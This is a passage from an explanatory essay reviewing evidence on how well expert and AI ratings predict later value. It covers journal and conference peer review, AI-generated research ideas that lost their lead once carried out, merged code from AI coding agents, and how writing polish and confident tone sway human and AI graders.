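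Huang's own data do show a link between scores and citations. Among rejected papers that had reappeared elsewhere, those that had narrowly missed acceptance had a median of 9 citations, against 5 for clear rejections. Tran and colleagues also found a positive correlation among rejected papers. Their results and Huang's can both be right, since reviewers may notice which papers others will find useful but not which ones will change a field's direction, and novel work can take a long time to be recognized.

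### What medical journals turned away

The most famous evidence against journal reviewers comes from *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), in which the sociologist Kyle Siler and his colleagues Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. They compared the citations of accepted papers with those of rejected papers published elsewhere, using submissions from 2003 and 2004 to Annals of Internal Medicine, The BMJ and The Lancet (Bloom, 2014, *Peer review and gatekeeping*).

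The journals generally chose well. Papers that editors rejected without sending them to reviewers later received fewer citations than papers that went out for review. But the 14 most-cited papers had all been rejected, one of them twice, according to a report quoted in Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014).

These journals reject most of the papers they receive, so the 14 rejections could be due to chance. If nine out of ten of the published papers in the sample had been rejected first, 14 papers drawn at random would all be rejects about 23% of the time. The result suggests that the journals were not especially good at spotting the most influential papers, but 14 papers are too few to show that they did worse than chance.

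Editors had also rejected many of the manuscripts without review, so reviewers weren't responsible for all the misses. Authors often revise a rejected paper before sending it elsewhere, so the version that became famous may have been better than the one the journal rejected, perhaps because of the reviewers' comments.

The Journal of General Internal Medicine, a smaller medical journal, kept its reviewers' ratings, which allows a more direct test. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues studied 507 of its submissions in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (2011). They divided each paper's citations over three years by the average, so 1 is typical, and counted unpublished papers as zero. Citation scores averaged 0.60 for papers rejected without review, 0.87 for papers rejected after review, and 1.56 for accepted papers.

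The ratings were poor predictors of impact. In a random pair of papers, one with above-average impact and one with below-average impact, the higher-impact paper had the better rating 59% of the time. Of the six qualities reviewers rated, clarity of writing had the strongest link with citations, and originality had no detectable link. This gives some support to the idea that confidence at NeurIPS reflected clarity.

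Jackson and colleagues are more positive about the editors' decisions. They class 71% as correct, meaning that the editors accepted a paper that went on to have above-average impact or rejected one that didn't. But citations are so uneven that only a third of the submissions had above-average impact, so the journal could have reached 67% by rejecting everything. It accepted 128 papers, and choosing that many at random would have given 59%.

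Among accepted papers, 57% had above-average impact, compared with 24% of the rest. Publication in the journal may explain some of this difference.

### Rejected papers in economics

A referee's judgment is easier to separate from the effect of publication in economics, because economists often post drafts before a journal decides whether to publish them. In *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), David Card and Stefano DellaVigna could therefore follow submissions to leading economics journals whether or not the journals accepted them. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that papers with better referee recommendations were more likely to become part of the most cited 2%.

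Better-rated papers received more citations even among those the journals had rejected. These papers never appeared in the journal whose referees rated them, so its prestige can't explain the link. The better ones may still have been published in more prominent venues elsewhere, which would add to their citations. But the same pattern appears at NeurIPS and ICLR, and it is hard to explain unless reviewers notice something that later readers also value.

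### A year of use

A paper's citations in the year after publication predict its later citations much better than reviewers' selections do. In *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) compared early citations with publication venue as predictors. For 3,710 computational linguistics papers from 2016, citations in 2017 correlated with citations in 2020 at 0.81. Acceptance by ACL, the field's main conference, correlated with citations at no more than 0.14 in any year they checked.

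The comparison is somewhat unfair to reviewers because acceptance is a yes-or-no label that hides differences in scores, while early citations are a sample of the outcome being predicted. Early citations also attract later ones, because people find papers through other papers' reference lists.

But averages show the same advantage. Biomedical papers from 2016 with at least 20 citations in the year after publication received an average of 56 citations in their fourth year. Papers in Science averaged 30 and papers in Nature 28, although both journals are among the most selective.

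## Research ideas, business plans and code: ratings before and after use

Someone who rates a research idea or a business plan has to guess the results that a reviewer of a finished paper can read. A developer who approves new code can read all of it but hasn't seen what happens when people use it. Researchers have tracked what happened to ideas, plans and code after they were rated. AI systems produced some of the ideas and much of the code in these studies.

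### Forty-three research ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the closest test to date of how well expert ratings of AI work predict its later value. In an earlier study by the same team, experts rated proposals for research on language models without knowing who wrote them. Researchers wrote some of the proposals, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the others. The experts rated the AI proposals higher, especially on how exciting they were and how well they were likely to work.

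For the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out from their preferred topics. The AI system had written 24 of these ideas and people had written 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, four or five per project, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

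| Score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after | Correlation of before and after, AI ideas | Correlation of before and after, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

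Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas more than a point higher than the human ideas for expected effectiveness. After the experiments, the AI ideas' effectiveness rating fell by 1.88 points to just over 4, slightly better than "mostly ineffective" on the reviewers' scale. The human ideas' rating fell by only 0.05 points. A difference this large between the two drops would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.003).

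Reviewers forecast the average effectiveness of human ideas almost exactly (4.83 against 4.78), but they couldn't tell which ideas would work (the correlation between the two sets of effectiveness scores was 0.02). For AI ideas, their forecast of the average was wrong as well.

With so few projects, however, the correlations are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and the −0.32 for excitement is also compatible with zero. Disagreement among reviewers also weakens the correlations. If a single reviewer is as reliable as those of the Austrian Science Fund (0.26), and each idea has three reviewers before the experiments and four afterwards, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.27. A study would need about 100 projects to have a good chance of detecting it. The ratings may therefore have carried some information about which AI ideas were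 better than other AI ideas. But most, and perhaps all, of the AI ideas' lead over the human ones disappeared.

### What the reviewers of the proposals missed

Reviewers often scored the proposals assuming that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict" and then described how good the paper would be if the method worked. After the experiments, nearly all reviewers took the actual results into account. They also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and other weaknesses that hardly anyone had mentioned before.

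Some AI proposals included more work than anyone could do in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate the output, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving out those six does not change the main result, so overambitious plans explain only part of the drop. Another AI proposal named a dataset that does not exist, which a reviewer could have discovered without any experiment.

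After the experiments, human ideas scored higher on all four measures, but this reversal could be chance. The differences are significant on three measures only if all 181 reviews count as separate evidence, but reviews of the same project all depend on the same idea and the same researcher's work. When each project counts once, none of the differences is significant.

The later scores are still expert ratings, although the reviewers had more information. These scores don't show whether anyone found the methods useful. The people who carried out AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, which could have hurt the results. However, reviewers rated the code about equally good in both groups and judged that both had followed the original ideas equally closely.

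Of the 66 researchers who began, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues attribute one case to an idea that was too vague and the rest to personal reasons. If people were more willing to abandon projects that were going badly, the finished projects would make the ideas look better than they were. The study also covered only ways of prompting language models. Newer AI systems may write better proposals, or proposals that only impress reviewers more, and scores given before the experiments can't show which.

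*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated and human economics research, and attributes 71% of the AI work's lower quality to weaker ideas and 29% to weaker execution. Idea quality and execution quality had a correlation of only 0.098, so even an accurate rating of an idea would be little help in predicting how well someone had carried it out. But the comparison did not follow ideas from a first rating to a later result, so it does not repeat Si and colleagues' test.

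In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) ran a blind test on 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair had one version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten of the pairs. Nobody tried those rewrites, so some might have been better. Still, experiments had shaped the other versions, and the judge often didn't see that advantage from the text alone.

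### Mentors choosing among new ventures

Investors' opinions of a business are hard to test, because their money helps the businesses they like. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) avoided much of this problem in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* by using records from a free mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their draft covers 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, most of them at a very early stage.

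A staff member wrote a short, jargon-free summary of each venture that said little about the founders. Each summary went to an average of 144 mentors, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives, who replied separately if they wanted to work with the venture. Usually about six replied. The same person wrote almost all the summaries, so founders could not attract mentors by writing well.

The number of interested mentors could hardly have caused a venture to succeed. The service never told founders how many had volunteered, and it gave each venture two to four mentors at the start regardless. The average venture met its mentors only about three times.

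By 2014, 22.4% of the ventures had recurring sales. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more mentor interest were 3.8 percentage points more likely to have them, after controlling for industry, patents and other characteristics. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09, close to the 0.08 between NIH scores and citations. The correlation might have been higher if the service had asked mentors to forecast success, but it only asked whether they wanted to help. One mentor reported looking for novelty and some benefit to people or the planet, and others preferred ventures far from their own experience.

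The link came from ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially those based on academic research or with a patent application. Scott and colleagues found no evidence that mentors could predict success among ventures in consumer websites, business software and consumer products. That group was larger (384 ventures against 221), so a small sample probably doesn't explain the result. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and reports the same difference between the two groups.

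Most of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and interest from mentors without doctorates predicted sales while interest from those with doctorates did not. These results suggest that the predictions didn't depend mainly on technical experts recognising sound technology. They don't show that expertise is useless, because few mentors knew any given industry, and the average opinion of a small group is less reliable than that of a much larger one. A large, varied group of moderately informed readers may predict better than a few specialists.

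### Business plan competitions and household products

Judges in business plan competitions give explicit scores, but the prizes can affect how the startups do later. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) covers 2,650 startups in 67 competitions. Judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.13. This understates their agreement, because standard kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement. The draft's breakdown of the variation in scores implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.3 for one judge, similar to the figures for grants and papers. Judges agreed most about the team and least about the business model, much as NIH reviewers agreed most about the applicant.

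Startups with higher average scores did better later. Gius notes that the scores themselves caused part of this, because winners receive money and attention, while founders may give up because of low scores. The largest competition offered up to $150,000 and a place in a startup support programme.

Among startups with the same average score, those that judges disagreed about more did better. Startups with 20% more disagreement later received about a third more funding. Gius argues that an idea everyone likes attracts imitators, so the most valuable ideas tend to have both admirers and doubters. If so, averaging the scores discards useful information.

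This conflicts with two results from science. Barnett and colleagues found that disagreement did not predict citations among 227 funded grants, and Wang found no detectable advantage for rejected papers with one enthusiastic reviewer. Startups may be different because competitors can copy a good idea. But Gius's outcome data are also limited, since fewer than half of the startups appear in the databases used, and the chance of a successful sale or stock market listing is often a forecast. Some venture capital funds invest if just one partner is enthusiastic, so divisive startups might raise more money without being better businesses. Among the half of startups with the least unusual descriptions, disagreement did not predict revenue or a successful sale or listing.

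David McKenzie and Dario Sansone found in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard* (2019) that judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition did not correlate with firms' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Basic facts such as the founder's age and the type of business predicted these outcomes slightly, but no method, including machine learning, predicted them well.

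Scott and colleagues cite three studies in which ratings were more predictive. Åstebro and Elhedhli found that expert evaluations of Canadian inventions predicted which ones reached the market. In a study of small firms in Ghana, those that scored higher in a business plan competition tended to grow more. The entrepreneurs in both studies learned their results, so encouragement could explain part of the link. Kornish and Ulrich (2014) found that experts' and consumer panels' ratings of raw ideas for household products predicted the finished products' sales.

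### When a merge is not a rating

Software gives researchers far more work to follow. Developers propose changes to a shared project in *pull requests*, which someone with permission then merges. AI coding agents now open many of these requests. A merge is not reliable evidence of an expert's approval, because often no human has reviewed the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

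People who review code usually know who wrote it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a case in which the AI agent Devin proposed deleting two lines from the open-source project crewAI to improve its performance. Nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the change within seven minutes. Two more of Devin's fixes to crewAI were also closed without approval and later approved when a human proposed them.

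Across five projects, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. The agents' code may have been worse on average, but in the crewAI cases the agent's change was the same as the person's. Developers may have ignored the agent's requests, in which case the lack of approval doesn't reflect a judgment of the code. GDPval's graders at least partly avoid this problem because they compare unlabelled work and must give a verdict.

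### How merged code fares

The follow-ups compare agent code with human code merged into the same projects. If merged code were equally good whoever wrote it, both kinds should need about the same number of fixes.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by another pull request in the previous 30 days. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months.

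| Study | Later event | Agent code compared with human code (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line, with each pull request counting equally | 0.83 times the rate (0.75–0.93) |
| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | 1.11 times the rate (0.85–1.45) |
| Xia and Miller | A change that corrects a fault | 1.49 times the rate (1.05–2.12) |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A verified fix within 30 days | 1.62 times the odds (1.10–2.39) |

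Agent code lasts about as long as human code, or somewhat longer, but the two studies that counted fixes found more of them in agent code. In Xia and Miller's data, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines after 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones. Most merged agent code therefore had no recorded fix, though these counts leave out bugs that nobody noticed or repaired.

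How long code lasts is a poor measure of its quality. Developers often change good code to add features, and they may leave bad code alone if nobody uses it. Later fixes are closer to what a reviewer is supposed to prevent. The effort a fix takes depends on who makes it, and the studies disagree about who makes most of them. The same agent made 70% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests, but in Xia and Miller's data, humans made more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents.

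The comparison may also be uneven because agents and people work on different tasks. Some of the "human" code probably had AI help, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

### Eighty-eight ways to analyse the same code

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much findings about code survival depend on method. They analysed the lines from their earlier study in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they tracked a line and whether they counted lines or pull requests. Code from agents supervised by a developer, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under nearly every choice.

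Results for Devin, which works more autonomously, depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single update can change thousands of lines, so the lines aren't independent. When the researchers grouped lines by project to account for this, only three of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

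Counting fixes also has problems, because classifying a change as a fix often depends on the words in the developer's description. In the earlier study, one version of this method searched for "auth" and matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their changes, which made agent code seem to need more preventive work. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the classifier. The higher rate of fixes in agent code is therefore less certain than its 95% interval suggests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide some independent support, because people checked a sample of the fixes in their study and an AI model read the rest.

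### Does review catch the problems?

Xia and Miller found that for each extra 10 percentage points of pull requests a project merged without review, the rate of later changes to its agent code, relative to human code, was about 6% higher. This is weak evidence that reviewers catch faults, because the interval for the effect only just excludes zero, the measure counts every kind of change, not just fixes, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

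Overall, individual pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a project, however, a pull request with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had 6.1 times the odds. Reviewers probably comment most on difficult changes, so their comments may be a useful warning even though they eventually accepted the code. A record that shows only the merge leaves out those comments.

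Simple facts about a code file can predict later changes to it better than its content does. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues trained a model on the content of agents' code to predict which files developers would later change. Given one file that developers changed and one that they didn't, the model ranked the changed file higher 70% of the time. A simpler model that used only a file's size and recent changes did so 78% of the time. This suggests that code's future depends partly on where it sits in a project. However, both models predicted changes rather than faults, and the comparison didn't involve human reviewers.

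None of these studies compares a reviewer's score for a particular code change with how much repair that change later needed. They show that agent and human code can pass the same checks and later need different amounts of repair, but they can't show whether higher-rated agent code needed less.

### When the reader is close to the user

The distinction between plans and finished work explains only some of the differences between these fields. Ratings of finished papers predict citations somewhat, while ratings of research proposals predicted little in Si and colleagues' study. But ratings of raw ideas for household products, which are also only plans, did predict sales.

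One possible explanation is that a person rating a household product is also a potential buyer, so the rating resembles the decision that determines the outcome. A reviewer of a research paper is in a similar position to a researcher deciding whether to cite it. But the outcome for a new prompting method depends on an experiment that no reader of the proposal has seen, and a consumer website's success depends on the tastes of thousands of strangers and on what competitors do. This account doesn't explain why the MIT mentors did better with medical devices and hardware, unless the need for such products is easier to recognise from a summary.

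People can rate something too early even after using it. Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives them common exams. Professors whom students rated higher also tended to raise grades in their own courses, so the ratings seemed accurate. But these professors' students did worse in the more advanced courses that followed. This is only an analogy to blind expert review, because students aren't experts in teaching and they know their professor. It shows, though, that ratings can agree with an early outcome and mispredict a later one. For a financial model, the early outcome might be a satisfied client, and the later one whether somebody can still update the model after a year.

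Ratings that are fair within one group of works can also mislead when used to compare groups. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers forecast the average effectiveness of human ideas well but overrated AI ideas by nearly two points. Someone choosing by these ratings between a human idea and an AI idea would usually have picked the AI idea, though the experiments gave no reason to prefer it. GDPval's graders have the advantage of reading finished work, but its headline win rates also come from choices between a person's deliverable and an AI system's.

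## Does polish raise expert ratings?

People and AI systems write differently, so a grader who compares their work is also comparing two styles. To find out whether polish affects ratings, researchers ask readers to rate the same content in better and worse presentation, so any difference in ratings must come from the presentation. Most of these experiments used students, crowdworkers or AI models as judges, and only a few used experts.

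### How ease of reading affects judgment

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes something in. It depends partly on the content, but also on the font, the vocabulary, the length of the sentences and how tired the reader is. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) reviews several decades of research on how fluency affects judgment. Easy reading feels pleasant, and people notice the feeling more readily than its cause. A reader judging whether a claim is true may take the feeling as a sign that the claim is familiar or sound. The effect shrinks or disappears if the reader notices an irrelevant cause, such as a bad font.

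Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others were in paler colours. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the paler ones at chance level. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Hearing a claim more than once has a much larger effect, about half a standard deviation.

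Fluency affects judgments more when some items are easier to read than others. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) found that photos beside trivia claims changed how true the claims seemed, but only when each person saw some claims with photos and some without. Blind pairwise comparison puts two styles side by side, which may strengthen the effect. But a grader who notices that one file only looks better may discount its appearance.

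People rely less on such feelings when they care about being accurate and can think without pressure. GDPval's graders spend more than an hour on a comparison, so they may be less susceptible than students judging one-line statements. But Schwarz and colleagues note that ease can also make people more confident in their own thoughts about a text, and that this happens most when the judgment matters to them.

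### Long words, an empty lecture and a bad font

Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86% said they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives in excerpts from graduate school applications with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Student readers gave the originals an average of 0.67 and the most inflated versions −2.1, on a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain acceptance).

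Automatic substitution can produce bad sentences, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse, replacing long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the simpler version's author as more intelligent, 4.8 against 4.3 out of 7. In another experiment, readers rated authors lower when the text was in a hard-to-read font. But when the cause of the difficulty was obvious, they overcorrected and rated authors higher.

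The paper reports the main effects in its first three experiments as significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The usual two-sided p-values, calculated from the paper's test statistics, are about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05.

Difficult language can also help a weak text. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) describes a study that used a post claiming that candy sparks when you crunch it because crushing its "plotens" can produce light. The word is invented and the explanation is circular, but the jargon hid this from readers. They lowered their ratings once they had to answer follow-up questions or explain it themselves. Long words may make a substantive text seem worse but an empty one seem better.

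*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), by Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, is the best-known demonstration that delivery can hide a lack of content. They hired an actor to pose as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" and lecture on game theory in medical education. He spoke fluently and with humour, but the talk consisted of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks. Fifty-five people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, saw the lecture live or on video, and most of their ratings were favourable.

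The study is weak evidence about expert review. The audience were professionals, but not in game theory. Nobody heard the same actor give a meaningful lecture, or heard the nonsense delivered badly, so the study can't show how much the delivery raised the ratings. It also didn't test whether anyone learned anything.

Some fluency effects have disappeared in larger studies. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that 40 students did better on trick questions in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 people and found no such benefit. These studies didn't test whether easier reading raises ratings, but their result is a reason to be cautious about small fluency experiments, including Oppenheimer's.

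### Thirty economists and thirty edited papers

The best test on experts is *Writing Matters*, an experiment by Feld, Lines and Ross (2023). They collected 30 unpublished papers from economics PhD students in New Zealand, only a few of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. One improved the structure and the other improved the sentences. The students checked that the meaning was unchanged.

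Thirty economists then each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version. All had PhDs and refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. None saw both versions of a paper or knew that some were edited, and only six guessed afterwards that the study was about writing.

| Economists' judgment | Original papers | Change with editing | Approximate 95% interval |
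|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, from 0 to 10 | 5.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | 59% | +8.4 points | 3 to 14 |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | 33% | +4.1 points | 0 to 8 |
| Chance of rejecting it without review | 48% | −5.1 points | −12 to 2 |

Editing raised ratings of overall quality by 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen edited paper would get a better rating than a randomly chosen original about 56% of the time. That is six percentage points above an even chance, similar to the five-point gain in GPT-5's win rate from a prompt mostly about layout. Feld and colleagues cite a finding that having once been an editor's colleague raises an author's chance of getting a paper past the editor's desk by 3.7 percentage points.

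Eighteen writing professionals rated the writing in the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations better. The economists rated it only 0.2 better, which was not clearly different from zero, yet they also rated the papers' overall quality 0.2 higher. Fluency theory predicts this if readers attribute the ease of reading to the research rather than the prose. But the economists may instead have understood the edited papers better and so recognised real merits. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

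The gains seemed larger for papers that were originally poorly written (0.29 against 0.12 standard deviations), but this difference could be chance. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, which Feld and colleagues compare to screening for a conference. A GDPval grader or a journal referee usually takes much longer. Feld's coauthors Corinna Lines and Libby Ross worked for the company that did the editing, though the team registered the experiment in advance.

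Feld and colleagues know of only one earlier experiment on how scientists evaluate academic writing, and its result was the opposite of theirs. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts rated the clearer versions lower. Feld's study is better evidence because it used more papers, professional editors, and whole papers rather than only conclusions. A smaller experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues supports Feld's result. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment as preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native.

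None of these experiments put an error into the papers, so they can't show whether good writing makes experts miss mistakes. They also don't compare how far good writing raises ratings with how far a serious error lowers them.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied missed mistakes directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, though their judges were crowdworkers rather than experts. They instructed AI models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

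The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers believed they contained more.

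Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores. They also found that factual errors lowered quality scores much less than a refusal to answer did.

In another test, crowdworkers saw an answer that belonged to a different question. The mismatch didn't make the answer any less accurate, but crowdworkers were more likely to mark it as containing factual errors. People seem to form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge the details. So even when graders score accuracy separately, style may still affect the accuracy score.

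In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowdworkers, experts and AI models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Giving accuracy and other qualities separate scores made the AI judges noticeably better at assessing accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations.

An expert is more likely than a crowdworker to know that a confident statement is false. But most professional deliverables contain figures and citations that nobody knows by heart, and an expert has to check those just as a crowdworker does. These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, whose errors were probably easier to find than those of current models.

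### Separating length and layout from content

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of ordinary users, who ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then running the ranking, tried to find out how much of each model's score came from the length and layout of its answers.

The usual ranking assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their strengths. Style control adds a term for how the two answers look:

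log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (style weight × style difference)

For length, the style difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that different features are comparable. An extra 20 words therefore makes a much bigger difference in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. The other style features are the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

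The regression estimates all the models' strengths and the style weights together. It can separate them because the same two models are compared many times, and which one gives the longer answer varies. If the longer answer tends to win whichever model wrote it, the weight for length goes up, and a model that always writes long answers gets a lower strength estimate for the same wins.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and the three layout features had weights of 0.019 to 0.031. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation of the length measure wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

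| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for layout | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The adjusted ranking is an imperfect measure of substance, because a longer answer may win by explaining more, and the adjustment then penalises the model for being thorough. LMSYS gives the example of a worked solution to a reasoning problem, which adds both length and quality. Only an experiment that changes the length and keeps the content fixed could separate their effects, and this analysis uses only observed votes.

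The ranking also depends on which style features the regression controls for. In 2025 Arena, as the ranking is now called, added emojis and emotional tone to these features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and models with a lively style, such as Grok-3, dropped in the ranking when the regression took tone into account. Any aspect of style that the regression leaves out still counts towards a model's strength.

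### AI reviewers and cautious prose

In October 2026 Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested six AI models as reviewers of scientific papers. The study used no human judges, so its results are not direct evidence about human experts, but they are relevant to automated graders such as the one the GDPval team built.

The team took 504 anonymised papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, with instructions to keep the claims and evidence the same. It also wrote one version with the varied vocabulary typical of native English writers, and one closer to non-native academic English but without mistakes. Each AI reviewer read one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 10.

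All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one. The ratio ranged from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many pairs tied, including 72% of those GPT-5.5 reviewed. But the differences could affect decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only the confident version above the acceptance line for 21% of papers, and only the cautious version for 3%. The native and non-native versions received nearly the same scores.

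In a study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, AI reviewers seem mostly to have penalised hedging, although the researchers conclude that they reward confident rhetoric. The original papers had 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", per thousand words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal academic prose. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them.

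The cautious versions may also have changed the substance a little. They scored 0.895 on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, which runs from 0 to 1, while the confident versions scored 0.965. A reviewer who reads that a method "appears to" work could reasonably conclude that the evidence is weaker. But the extra hedges weren't in the originals, so if the results are the same, lower scores for the cautious versions are still a mistake.

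*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) also reports that AI judges are sensitive to style, giving it more weight than factual accuracy and safety. An automated grader could therefore reproduce human preferences for style and introduce others.

### Clear writing is part of the product

Clear writing is part of what a client pays for in a report. Feld and colleagues don't think reviewers should ignore writing quality, because clear papers are easier for other researchers, officials and the public to understand. They cite an experiment in which students understood research abstracts better when the writing was improved. If readers would also understand the edited economics papers better and use them more, the higher ratings were partly correct.

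Nobody has followed those papers to find out. Comparisons of published papers don't answer the question, because some found that better-written papers had more impact, some found that they had less, and some found no difference. The clearer papers at the general medicine journal tended to get more citations, and the same may be true at NeurIPS.

This defence works better for some kinds of polish than for others. A clear structure helps a reader find the recommendation in a report, and a legible table helps someone copy the right figure. A confident tone helps only if the confidence is justified. If an analyst had to guess next year's sales, the client is better off knowing that the figure is a guess, even if saying so makes the report less impressive. Graders who reward clear headings may therefore predict usefulness better than graders who reward certainty.

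### Good writing as a sign of care

Polish that doesn't help the user could still be informative if careful people produce more of it. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask a similar question, whether people are justified in using ease of processing as a cue to truth. The answer depends on how often ease and truth occur together.

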